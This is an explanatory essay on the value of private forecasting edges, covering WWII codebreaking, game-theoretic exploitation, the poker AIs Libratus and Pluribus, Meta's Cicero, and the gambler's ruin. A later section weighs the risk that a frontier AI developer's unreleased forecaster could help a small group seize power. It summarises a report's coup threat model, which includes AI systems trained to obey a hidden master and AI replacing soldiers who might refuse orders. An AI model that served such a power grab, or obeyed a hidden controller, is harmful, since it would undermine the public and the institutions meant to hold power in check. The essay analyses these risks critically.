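Throughout 1942, the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, also read the cipher that the Allies used for convoys. By December they could read 80% of its messages, according to Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, an extract from his book on wartime intelligence. Some of the extra losses in 1942 came from this codebreaking, so comparing that year with 1941 exaggerates what Ultra was worth.

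The US Navy study tried to measure the German edge using 266 convoys that crossed between July 1942 and March 1944. The Germans had useful decrypts about 98 of them. U-boats found 49% of those convoys and 26% of the others. But the Germans knew most about the convoys in early 1943, when they also had the most U-boats at sea, so the analysts used a measure that allows for this:

contacts = Q × (N/A) × T.

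N is the number of convoys in an area A, and T is the total number of days that U-boats spent there. Q is the area that one U-boat effectively searched in a day. Q was 1,750 square miles for convoys about which the Germans had no useful decrypts, and 2,850 for the others. By this measure, decrypts made a U-boat about 60% better at finding convoys.

Allied codebreaking had the opposite effect. For convoys that the Germans knew nothing useful about, Q fell from 2,450 square miles in the second half of 1942 to 1,400 in the first five months of 1943, a drop of about 40%. Aircraft and bad weather probably caused some of the drop.

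U-boats sank 162 ships from the 98 convoys mentioned in the German decrypts and 101 from the other convoys. If the Germans had found those 98 only three fifths as often, they would have sunk about 65 fewer ships, a quarter of the total.

In February 1943, Allied and German codebreakers competed over convoy ON 166. On the 17th Bletchley read an order that put U-boats in its path, and the Allies moved it south. The next day the B-Dienst read the convoy's position, and Dönitz stretched his patrol line to cover the new route. Bletchley read that order on the 19th, and the Allies moved the convoy south again. The B-Dienst noticed this too, and Dönitz sent four more U-boats to extend the line. Bletchley read that order on the 20th, but by then a U-boat had already found the convoy. Over the next six days the Germans sank 15 ships and lost two U-boats.

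Neither side knew at the time that the other was reading its messages. An edge in predicting a rival is worth much less when the rival has a similar edge, and in this case which side benefited depended on a day's delay.

### Midway

In spring 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. They learned that Japan was preparing a large attack on a place code-named AF. Rochefort believed AF was Midway, a small American atoll about 1,300 miles north-west of Honolulu, but some officers in Washington expected an attack elsewhere.

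The codebreakers tested whether AF meant Midway. They asked the base there, over an undersea cable that the Japanese couldn't tap, to radio an uncoded message saying that its freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of fresh water. Other decrypts revealed the approximate date of the attack and many of the ships that would take part.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled two aircraft carriers from the South Pacific. Dockyard workers patched up a third, the *Yorktown*, in about three days after it came back badly damaged from another battle. Nimitz had all three waiting north-east of Midway before Japanese submarines arrived to watch for them. Without the decrypts, his carriers would probably have been too far away to surprise the Japanese fleet.

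The Americans still had to find and hit the four Japanese carriers. On the morning of 4 June, American torpedo planes attacked with almost no fighter protection. The Japanese shot down most of them, and no torpedo hit a carrier. Most of one American carrier's dive bombers never found the enemy. Another group, under Wade McClusky, reached the expected position and found no ships. McClusky kept searching although his planes were short of fuel, and spotted a Japanese destroyer hurrying to rejoin the fleet after hunting an American submarine. He followed its course to the carriers. His planes and the *Yorktown*'s attacked at almost the same moment and wrecked three carriers in about five minutes. The Americans sank the fourth later that day and lost the *Yorktown*.

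The historian Raymond Carr, reviewing Keegan's book, writes that Midway could have gone either way, and that American industry would have beaten Japan in the end, so the battle only brought victory sooner. The decrypts gave Nimitz a chance to ambush a stronger fleet, but the Americans might still have lost if the destroyer had taken a different course.

### Crete

A year earlier, British and Commonwealth troops lost Crete despite knowing the plan of attack. Before the invasion in May 1941, German air force messages revealed that paratroopers would land near the island's airfields, and roughly when. The commander on Crete, General Bernard Freyberg, received this information in good time. He had about 40,000 men, including Greek troops, against about 22,000 Germans.

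Many of Freyberg's men had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons, vehicles or radios. Germany controlled the air, and the last few British fighters left the day before the attack. Freyberg also kept troops on the coast because he expected a large landing from the sea. Some historians think he expected it because he misread a decrypt.

The decisive mistake came at Maleme airfield. On the first night, a New Zealand battalion commander lost contact with some of his companies, assumed they were gone, and withdrew from the hill overlooking the runway. Better knowledge of the German plan would not have helped him locate his own men. The Germans took the hill and began flying in reinforcements the next day, and within two weeks they held Crete.

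The decrypts did have some effect. German paratroopers landed among defenders who were waiting for them, and Hinsley argues that this made the German success a Pyrrhic victory. Germany lost thousands of men, and Hitler never again ordered an airborne attack on that scale. Keegan, quoted by Carr, credits the outcome to the "almost mindless courage" of the German soldiers.

Accurate intelligence is also worth nothing if the person in charge doesn't believe it. In July 1942 a British intelligence officer correctly judged that the battleship *Tirpitz* had not left its Norwegian anchorage to attack convoy PQ 17, bound for the Soviet Union. As Beesly recounts, the head of the Royal Navy overruled the officer and ordered the convoy to scatter. U-boats and aircraft then sank most of its ships one by one.

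### The cost of keeping the secret

Whenever the Allies acted on a decrypt, they risked showing the Germans that their cipher was insecure. In June 1941 the Royal Navy sank or captured a series of German supply ships within weeks, largely thanks to decrypts. The German navy investigated the losses. Russell reports that it blamed spies and chance, but suspects that not everyone on the naval staff believed this. The navy introduced the new U-boat cipher eight months later.

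The British tried to hide their codebreaking by giving the enemy another explanation for their attacks. In the Mediterranean, they often learned from decrypts when a supply ship would sail for North Africa. Before attacking, they usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of the crew, so that the Germans and Italians would think it had found the ship. This used up aircraft and time, and a ship could escape if fog grounded the aircraft.

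Using a visible aircraft could be worthwhile even if it let some ships escape. Suppose that each attack sinks one ship but has a 2% chance of making the enemy change the cipher. On average, the source will last for 50 attacks, which will sink 50 ships. If the aircraft halves the risk but lets a fifth of the ships escape, the source will last for an average of 100 attacks, which will sink 80 ships.

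The Americans protected Ultra by telling almost nobody about it. Only three people in the headquarters that directed the war against the U-boats handled the decrypts, and commanders at sea didn't know the decrypts existed. Knowles, one of the three, says his section never used a decrypt without supporting evidence, such as a sighting or a bearing on a U-boat's radio.

The Allies may have missed some opportunities because of this caution. In spring 1943 they learned of several places where U-boats would meet to refuel, but didn't attack. The Operations Evaluation Group couldn't tell whether the Allies lacked the ships or wanted to protect the source. That summer the Allies took more risks. American carrier groups sank 15 U-boats in the middle of the Atlantic, many of them at or near refuelling points, but the Germans kept using the cipher.

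After Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* almost revealed that the US had broken Japanese codes when it reported that the Navy had known the Japanese plans in advance. The government considered prosecuting, but dropped the case rather than draw more attention to the story, which Japan apparently never noticed.

The Germans lost their own edge partly by using it. When the Allies diverted a convoy in March 1943, Dönitz responded so quickly that the American codebreakers reading his orders became convinced the Germans were reading Allied messages. Another German signal referred directly to the B-Dienst's results. The Allies changed their convoy cipher in June, and the B-Dienst could read almost nothing useful afterwards. A forecaster who works from public information can't lose a source this way, but a suspicious rival can still change plans.

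### How much difference Ultra made

Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley during the war, is often quoted as saying that Ultra shortened it by two to four years. In his 1992 lecture, he argues that without Ultra, Germany's General Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in summer 1942, setting back the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. The U-boats would also have held out for longer, and the Allies might have had to postpone the invasion of Normandy until 1946. By then Germany would have had stronger coastal defences, faster submarines and more jet aircraft.

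Hinsley rejects the idea that Ultra won the war by itself, and he admits that this kind of reasoning is speculative. It holds only if the Allies would not have made up for the missing intelligence in other ways, such as by moving aircraft from bombing Germany to protecting convoys. The United States also had an atomic bomb by summer 1945, which makes a delay of several years harder to believe. Hinsley raises the question of the bomb but doesn't answer it. Rohwer, who expected a delay of months, speculates that the war might have ended with an atomic bomb on Berlin.

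Keegan argues that force decides wars and that intelligence only helps. In his view, the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without codebreakers. He points out that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, or 0.6%. But codebreaking is one reason so few were sunk, so Keegan can't use this figure to show that it was unnecessary. The 0.6% is also an average, and in March 1943 some convoys lost a fifth of their ships.

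Reviewing Keegan's book *Intelligence in War*, Warner objects that no working historian of intelligence thinks intelligence wins wars alone. A Hoover Institution review argues that Keegan's own examples support the opposite conclusion to his. In the American Civil War, for instance, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson held off a much larger army for as long as he had better information.

Keegan is probably right about who would have won, but Ultra may still have saved many months and many lives. It made the most difference when the two sides were closely matched, much as a small edge in forecasting matters most in close calls. In July 1942 Rommel was running out of supplies as the British neared the end of their retreat, and their commander, General Claude Auchinleck, thought that without Ultra the Germans would have reached Cairo. At Crete the defenders were too poorly equipped to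 make full use of what they knew. When the British attacked Rommel at El Alamein that October, they were reading his messages continuously, but Hinsley thinks this mattered less than their advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

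## Predicting opponents who adapt: poker and Diplomacy

Matching pennies, a children's game, is about the simplest contest between a forecaster and an opponent who can adapt. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar from the second; otherwise, the second wins a dollar from the first. So the first player tries to predict the second, who tries to be unpredictable.

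A first player who predicts correctly 55% of the time wins 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 dollars per round on average. Unlike a racehorse, the second player can respond to being predicted, in this case by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. Any prediction then has a 50% chance of being right, so the first player's average gain is zero.

### Equilibrium play and exploitation

When both players toss their coins, neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It is especially useful in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side.

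Safe play can miss chances to profit. Suppose the second player shows heads 55% of the time. A first player who keeps tossing a coin gains nothing from this, while one who always shows heads wins an average of $0.10 per round. Adjusting one's play to profit from an opponent's mistakes is called exploitation, and it creates a new weakness. An opponent who notices can switch to tails and win a dollar per round, so one bad round wipes out ten rounds of average profit. Showing heads only 60% of the time is more cautious, but it cuts the gain to $0.02 and the possible loss to $0.20, so the possible loss is still ten times the gain.

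Exploiting a larger mistake gains much more relative to the risk. Against someone who shows heads 80% of the time, always showing heads wins 0.60 per round on average, and a single round of retaliation wipes out less than two rounds' profit. An exploiter who sees the opponent change can also go back to tossing the coin.

### How long an edge can stay hidden

An opponent needs time to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. After n rounds of one-dollar bets, luck typically shifts the total by about √n dollars. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time expects to be 0.10n dollars ahead, which is twice the typical effect of luck after 400 rounds, when the expected lead is $40. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time reaches that point after 25 rounds, with an expected lead of $10.

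A forecaster that gains g per round reaches this point after 4/g² rounds, with total winnings of 4/g. If the opponent then starts tossing a coin, the weaker forecaster wins four times as much in total but takes 16 times as long. Someone with the stronger forecaster could win the same $40 by using it in a quarter of the rounds and tossing a coin in the rest.

It is even better to choose those rounds by their stakes. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may or may not be able to observe an opponent's behaviour. An opponent who suspects that someone is listening hedges its communications. In equilibrium, a spy who is listening waits at first, which encourages the opponent to communicate more openly, and only later takes advantage. In a game of matching pennies with 99 rounds for $1 followed by one for $1,000, using a 55% forecaster from the start would win about $10 before the final round.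 But it might also alert the opponent and lose the $100 that the forecaster is worth in that round. The Allies faced a similar choice whenever they considered acting on a decrypted message.

People seem to handle this trade-off reasonably well. *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, from the Paris School of Economics, describes an experiment by Nicolas Jacquemet and Frédéric Koessler with repeated zero-sum games in which one player knew something the other did not. The private information always helped the player who had it. Informed players couldn't hide it completely even when that was the best strategy, but they lost little as a result, because they became more careful as the losses from revealing it grew.

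### When a known edge hurts its owner

A forecasting edge in matching pennies can at worst become worthless. But in contests where the two sides share some interests, a player can be worse off with an edge that the rival knows about than with no edge.

Suppose two companies, A and B, must decide at the same time whether to build a new factory. Two new factories would flood the market. The companies' profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

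| | B builds | B doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | A 0, B 0 | A 9, B 2 |
| A doesn't build | A 2, B 9 | A 6, B 6 |

If neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each builds with a probability of 60%. Building then earns 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average, and not building earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, so neither company can gain by changing its plans. (There are two more equilibria, in which one company always builds and the other never does, but two identical companies have no obvious way to decide which should give way.)

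Suppose A acquires a perfect forecaster of B's decisions. If B doesn't know, it still builds 60% of the time, and A builds only when B won't. A's average profit rises by 1.2, to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8. But if B does know, it will build every time, because A will foresee this and choose not to build, earning 2 instead of 0. A's profit is then 1.6 lower than it was without the forecaster.

A couldn't keep such a powerful forecaster secret for long, because exactly one of the two companies would build every time. Without the forecaster, that would happen 48% of the time, and the chance of it happening five times in a row would be only about 2.5%.

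Tauman and Barrachina, in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, find the same reversal in a model of a monopolist and a company that spies on it before deciding whether to enter its market. If both sides know how accurate the spying is, the spying company prefers less accurate spying, and perfect spying benefits the monopolist. The result is the opposite if only the spying company knows. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, because the rivals' knowledge changes too. If one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same, that player can't be worse off.

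A forecast may benefit another company more than the one that receives it. B's profit rises from 3.6 to 9 when A openly has a perfect forecaster, so B would pay an outsider up to 5.4 to supply A with accurate forecasts of B's own plans. A would pay at most 1.2 to get them in secret. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) studies an outsider of this kind, called a "maven", who has information that the players need and can influence the game by choosing what to tell them.

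*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or harms both. The exception is zero-sum games in which the players start with the same beliefs. At the other extreme, *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, describes a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, a single outcome is best for all the players, as when two drivers choose which side of the road to use. Most business and political rivalries lie in between, because the two sides want to beat each other but also want to avoid a price war or an armed conflict.

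Knowing more about events also doesn't guarantee knowing what other people will do. In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) analyse two investors who must each decide whether to back a project. For example, the project might be equally likely to be worth −1, 0.75 or 2 to each investor if both back it, while an investor who backs it alone gets 1 less. Investor 1 knows the value exactly. Investor 2 sees only a signal, which is bad if the value is −1, good if it is 2, and randomly good or bad if it is 0.75.

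Investor 2's best strategy is to follow the signal. If the project is middling, Investor 1 backs it without knowing whether Investor 2 will join in, and earns 0.25 on average. Investor 2 backs it only after a good signal and is never alone, so earns 0.375. The example shows how someone who understands the situation perfectly can do worse because a partner understands it badly. It doesn't show that Investor 1 would gain by knowing less, since it only compares the two investors with each other.

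### Poker

AI systems surpassed the best human poker players mainly by being hard to exploit. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in all. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

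Libratus won decisively with a very small average advantage per hand. The reported p-value of 0.0002 implies that luck typically moved the result of a single hand by about 14 big blinds, almost a hundred times Libratus's average gain. A gambler who wins 50.5% of even-money bets has about the same edge relative to luck. After 100 hands, Libratus would still have been behind about 46% of the time.

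Libratus learned by playing simulated hands against itself. After each hand, it calculated how much better or worse it would have done with other actions and added the difference to each action's running total, called regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. During the match, Libratus also calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand.

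Libratus made almost no attempt to model the professionals it played. Brown and Sandholm explain that an AI that tries to exploit an opponent's mistakes usually becomes exploitable itself. Each night, however, the program identified bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its own strategy covered poorly, then calculated better responses that would work against any opponent.

Tests on simplified versions of poker show that relying on a prediction of the opponent can be dangerous. Some earlier programs planned the rest of a hand by assuming that the opponent was following a strategy calculated in advance. In one version of the game, this cut the amount that a perfect opponent could win from 0.091 big blinds per hand to 0.006. In another, it raised that amount from 0.041 to 0.397, because the opponent could switch to a different strategy. A method that guarded against such switches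 reduced the possible loss in all three versions tested.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, extended the approach to six players. Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against it over 12 days. Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. With a one-tailed p-value of 0.028, the evidence is weaker than for Libratus, even though the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. In a second test, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which beat them by an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand. Its basic strategy would have cost about $144 to compute at the cloud prices of the time.

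With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, but Pluribus used a fixed strategy that took no account of its opponents' habits. Before each action, it calculated what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets would reveal little about its actual hand. In the main test, each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could track each opponent's behaviour from day to day. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady, which suggests the professionals never found a weakness.

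Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2*, but that people learned to beat them after gaining more experience. They suggest this may have been because the training methods didn't guarantee an equilibrium. Opponents could likewise learn to beat a group that wins its first few contests with a forecaster.

### Diplomacy

A poker player can win without cooperating with anybody, but this is hardly possible in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies to advance, but promises aren't binding, so they have to predict whether their neighbours will keep their word.

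A program can't learn this by playing only against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues found in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did badly with several human players, because it hadn't learned how people expect allies to behave. The system they built for Meta's AI laboratory, Cicero, instead combined a language model with a program that predicted the other players' moves.

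The predictions started from a model trained to imitate people, using records from 125,261 online games. It gave each possible move a probability τ, based on the board and the conversation so far. But imitation alone can be misled by what players say, so Cicero also considered what each player stood to gain. It assumed that a player chooses the probabilities π that maximise

expected value of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

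where D is the relative entropy between π and the imitation model's forecast. The solution gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(move) × exp(value of move / λ).

Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. The chance of an attack rises to only 22% if λ is 1, but to 40% if λ is 0.1, and an attack is almost certain if λ is 0.01. Because the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the program repeated the calculation many times, updating its forecast for each player in turn.

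An earlier test without negotiation showed why the combination works. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that the pure imitation model predicted human moves well but played weakly, while programs trained only by self-play predicted those moves poorly. With λ at 0.1, the combined method predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher than it did.

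Cicero updated its forecasts as the other players talked. In one example, playing as France, it offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance that England would withdraw at 85% and began to move its own forces away. When England replied angrily, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its armies on the coast. It judged whether a player would keep a promise by whether breaking it would benefit that player, and had no separate lie detector.

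From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share for seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five games.

These results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from predicting people and how much from good tactics. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which probably favoured a computer. Cicero's opponents also had little chance to adapt. They didn't know they were playing against an AI, and because usernames were hidden during games, they couldn't learn an opponent's habits from one game to the next. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so its record is weak evidence of how well a current system could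 predict human negotiators.

### Many small rounds

Libratus's victory shows how much a tiny advantage can add up over thousands of hands. The gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability, shows how much this depends on the number of rounds. In the problem, two players have N chips between them. In each round, one chip changes hands, and the first player wins it with probability p. They play until one of them has all the chips.

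Let P(i) be the first player's chance of winning everything when holding i chips. After one round the player has either i + 1 or i − 1 chips, so

P(i) = p P(i + 1) + (1 − p) P(i − 1).

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, this rearranges to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = r × [P(i) − P(i − 1)], where r = (1 − p)/p.

So each extra chip adds r times as much to the chance of winning as the one before it. A player with no chips has already lost, so P(0) = 0. If the first chip adds c, then i chips give a chance of

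c(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹) = c(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r).

A player with all N chips has won, so P(N) = 1. This fixes c and gives

P(i) = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ).

If p is exactly 50%, r is 1 and each chip adds the same amount to the chance, so the chance is i/N. The table is for a player who starts with a tenth of the chips.

| Starting chips | Chance of winning everything, 50% per round | 51% per round | 55% per round | Average length of the contest at 51% |
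|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 12% | 21% | 9 rounds |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 34% | 87% | 1,180 rounds |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 98% | almost 100% | 44,000 rounds |

When the underdog has a 1-point edge, staking a smaller share of the chips on each round is enough to raise their chance of winning everything from 12% to near certainty.

The richer player therefore has good reason to insist on larger stakes. Suppose the players bet all of the poorer player's chips in every round. A player who starts with a tenth of the chips and wins 51% of rounds has about an 11% chance of winning everything, compared with 10% for a player with no edge.

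The formula also assumes that the edge never changes. In the contest with 1,000 chips, a player who wins 51% of rounds gains an average of 0.02 chips per round. By the earlier calculation, this gain can be distinguished from luck after about 10,000 rounds. By then the player has won around 200 chips and holds about 300. If the opponent then becomes unpredictable, the rest of the contest is fair, and the player's chance of winning everything is about 30% instead of 98%.

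Few political or corporate contests have anywhere near 1,180 rounds. A company that made ten comparable moves against a competitor each year would need more than a century to play that many, and a party contesting a presidential election every four years would need over 4,700 years. Heads of government and chief executives therefore lack the breadth that made Medallion's small edge so valuable. The rounds also aren't equal or independent, because a party that wins an election can change the voting rules, and a company that wins a large customer can use the revenue to compete for the next one. The loser usually gets another chance, since a struggling company can raise more money and a party that loses one election can contest the next.

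## A private forecaster inside a frontier AI developer

Companies that build the most advanced AI models use them internally before selling them. If one of these unreleased models could forecast better than anything on sale, the few people who controlled it would have an edge that nobody outside the company could buy. The edge would last until the company released the model or a competitor caught up. Some researchers worry that even a temporary lead of this kind could help a small group seize power.

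### The argument from exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed version of this argument, which has five premises.

1. AI will surpass the best human experts at skills that help people seize power, including weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. A developer could run millions of copies at once.
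2. Very few organisations will have the best systems. The cost of training is rising, and a company whose AI does its own research could pull far ahead. Governments might also merge several projects into one for security.
3. These organisations will keep their most powerful capabilities private or release them late. Companies already use models for months before the public gets them, and a few months could mean an enormous gap if progress speeds up.
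4. Within each organisation, access will narrow to a few people. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use, and fewer employees will need the newest model once AI has replaced human researchers.
5. Nobody else will have comparable help, so nobody will be able to keep the group in check. It could use its advantage to win elections, choose allies and exploit legal loopholes, or to take control by force.

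The argument depends on exclusive access, because Davidson and colleagues think a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. It also assumes AI much more advanced than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025. In an appendix on strategy, forecasting and persuasion, they concede that it is unclear how large an advantage AI will have over people in these areas. They don't estimate the advantage, but they recommend precautions because it could be dangerous.

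### What forecasting contributes

Most of the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe need much more than forecasting. They include hacking military robots, secretly building an army of drones, and training AI systems to obey a hidden master. A forecaster can't do any of these things, but it could estimate how a court will rule, which legislators might change sides, or whether the army would stay loyal to the government.

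Suppose a plan needs five independent steps to go right, and better forecasts raise the chance of each from 55% to 60%. The chance that the whole plan works rises noticeably, from 5% to 8%, but the plan would still probably fail. If AI systems that never disobey raised the chance of each step to 95%, the plan would work 77% of the time.

An accurate forecaster would also discourage many attempts to seize power by showing that they were likely to fail. But Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might try are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy opening. A forecaster could help them recognise one, so it would be more dangerous in a country with weak institutions.

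### Competitors, slow institutions and the need for people

A single developer may not stay ahead for long. Three developers' systems were already forecasting about as well as superforecasters in July 2026, and competing developers also have unreleased models. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that competition could keep giving the public better models and that slower developers might catch up.

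This objection is weaker when the group's rivals are politicians or generals who don't use AI forecasts. But the group wouldn't need exclusive access to have an edge over them, and they could remove that edge by paying for a commercial forecaster.

Political institutions also move slowly. Elections, court cases and major laws take months or years, so a six-month lead might cover only a few important decisions. But these institutions also respond slowly to threats. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could advance so quickly that elections come too rarely to have much influence.

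Finally, a plan needs people to carry it out. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people to fight hard to keep their positions, and says having very good AI doesn't automatically put anyone in charge of an institution.

Davidson and colleagues agree that even dictators have always relied on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but argue that AI systems could eventually replace these people. That would be a much bigger change than better forecasting, and it would be dangerous even if the systems predicted events no better than people do.

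### How long the lead might last

Alexander's estimate of six months and Metaculus's of nine suggest how far a specialised system is ahead of a chatbot used on its own. Outsiders can build or buy specialised systems too, so these estimates don't measure an exclusive lead. Alexander also expected general models to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026.

Only the developer can use its unreleased model. Davidson and colleagues say the delay before release is "months" but don't give an average, so the table assumes three to six. It also assumes that the developer adds a good scaffold and that AI forecasters keep gaining 0.9 points a month on Alexander's Metaculus-based scale, as he estimated in July 2026.

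| What the rivals use | Developer's lead | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised forecasters built on released models | 3–6 months | 3–5 |
| Ordinary chatbots | 9–15 months | 8–14 |

Rivals who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be further behind, because these models trail the best commercial ones by some months. But once an open-weight model catches up with the private forecaster, the developer's exclusive lead is over for good, because nobody can take back the downloaded copies.

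Alexander's lowest ceiling for AI is roughly 14 points above the traders in his imaginary market. With that lead, forecasts typically differ from a 50% price by 14 percentage points. The typical difference grows with the square root of the lead, so a 5-point lead would give a difference of about 8 percentage points. A developer with a 5-point lead would pick the right side of evenly balanced questions about 58% of the time, while its rivals could do no better than 50%.

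If AI progress doubled in speed, the same delay would give the company a lead of twice as many points. If forecasting accuracy is close to a natural limit, the lead would be smaller no matter how long the company kept its model private.

### Do companies take advice from unreleased models?

Companies use models they haven't released. Davidson and colleagues report that employees often have access to versions with few safety restrictions, and that many AI researchers need powerful models for their work.

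The evidence that executives use unreleased models to make strategic decisions is much weaker. In a footnote to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander reports that someone who had read a draft suggested AI companies were already doing this. He describes this person as having "minimal inside information but generally good judgment", and doesn't name a company or a decision. The suggestion is plausible, since an executive with a capable assistant would probably ask it for advice. But it doesn't show that the advice was good, or that the model forecast better than the ones competitors were using.

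### Aschenbrenner's fund

Some people have already made money from their knowledge of AI progress without a private forecaster. The best-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*, in 2024 and based a hedge fund of the same name on its ideas. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) put the fund's size at $1.5 billion in October 2025.

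The fund bet heavily on memory-chip makers and data-centre companies, and gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). Borrowing probably explains much of this gain. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars per dollar of its own. An investor who borrows $3.50 per dollar of capital holds $4.50 of shares. Before interest, that investor gains 450% if the shares double in price, but loses everything if they fall by about 22%.

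In July 2026 traders began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, and memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against it, expecting it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. At the end of the month, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public holdings at more than 10% below market value. Citadel later closed out the positions at a profit, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026).

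The fund survived, partly because it kept a large stake in Anthropic, which was still a private company. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had $539 in June and about $189 in September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35 in September.

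Many investors probably joined late. According to Roytburg, the fund reached $45 billion before the crash, 30 times its size the previous October, but its gains in the first half of the year would have multiplied existing money by only 5.4. About $10 billion was left after the sale to Citadel.

Aschenbrenner may have been right about AI and still have borrowed too much. For an investment that can be bought and sold continuously, the Kelly criterion says to hold

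f = μ/σ²

dollars of shares per dollar of capital, where μ is the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing and σ is the typical yearly fluctuation. Suppose both are 50%, which would be an excellent return from very volatile shares. The best holding is then $2 per dollar of capital. The long-run growth rate is

fμ − f²σ²/2,

which falls to zero at $4 per dollar. An investor who correctly expected a return of 50% a year would therefore gain nothing in the long run by holding that much.

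The fund's results are weak evidence of general forecasting skill. Its main investments all depended on demand for AI hardware growing faster than other investors expected, so it was close to making one very large bet, whereas Medallion made thousands of small ones.

The fund's troubles also attracted regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked banks for information about the fund's trading, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). This doesn't mean that the fund is the focus of an investigation, and the fund said it would cooperate. Its next public filing showed a 92% drop in the holdings it has to disclose, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). That figure doesn't measure the fund's losses. By November Aschenbrenner was exploring plans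 to rebuild the fund and borrow again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

### Employees who bet on their own companies

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential company information to bet on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that cites a message to staff from Fidji Simo, a senior executive. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that an outside data firm had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, though their timing alone doesn't show that any of the accounts belonged to OpenAI staff.

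In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential data. The bets were on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then made new bets after internal data showed another singer in the lead. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

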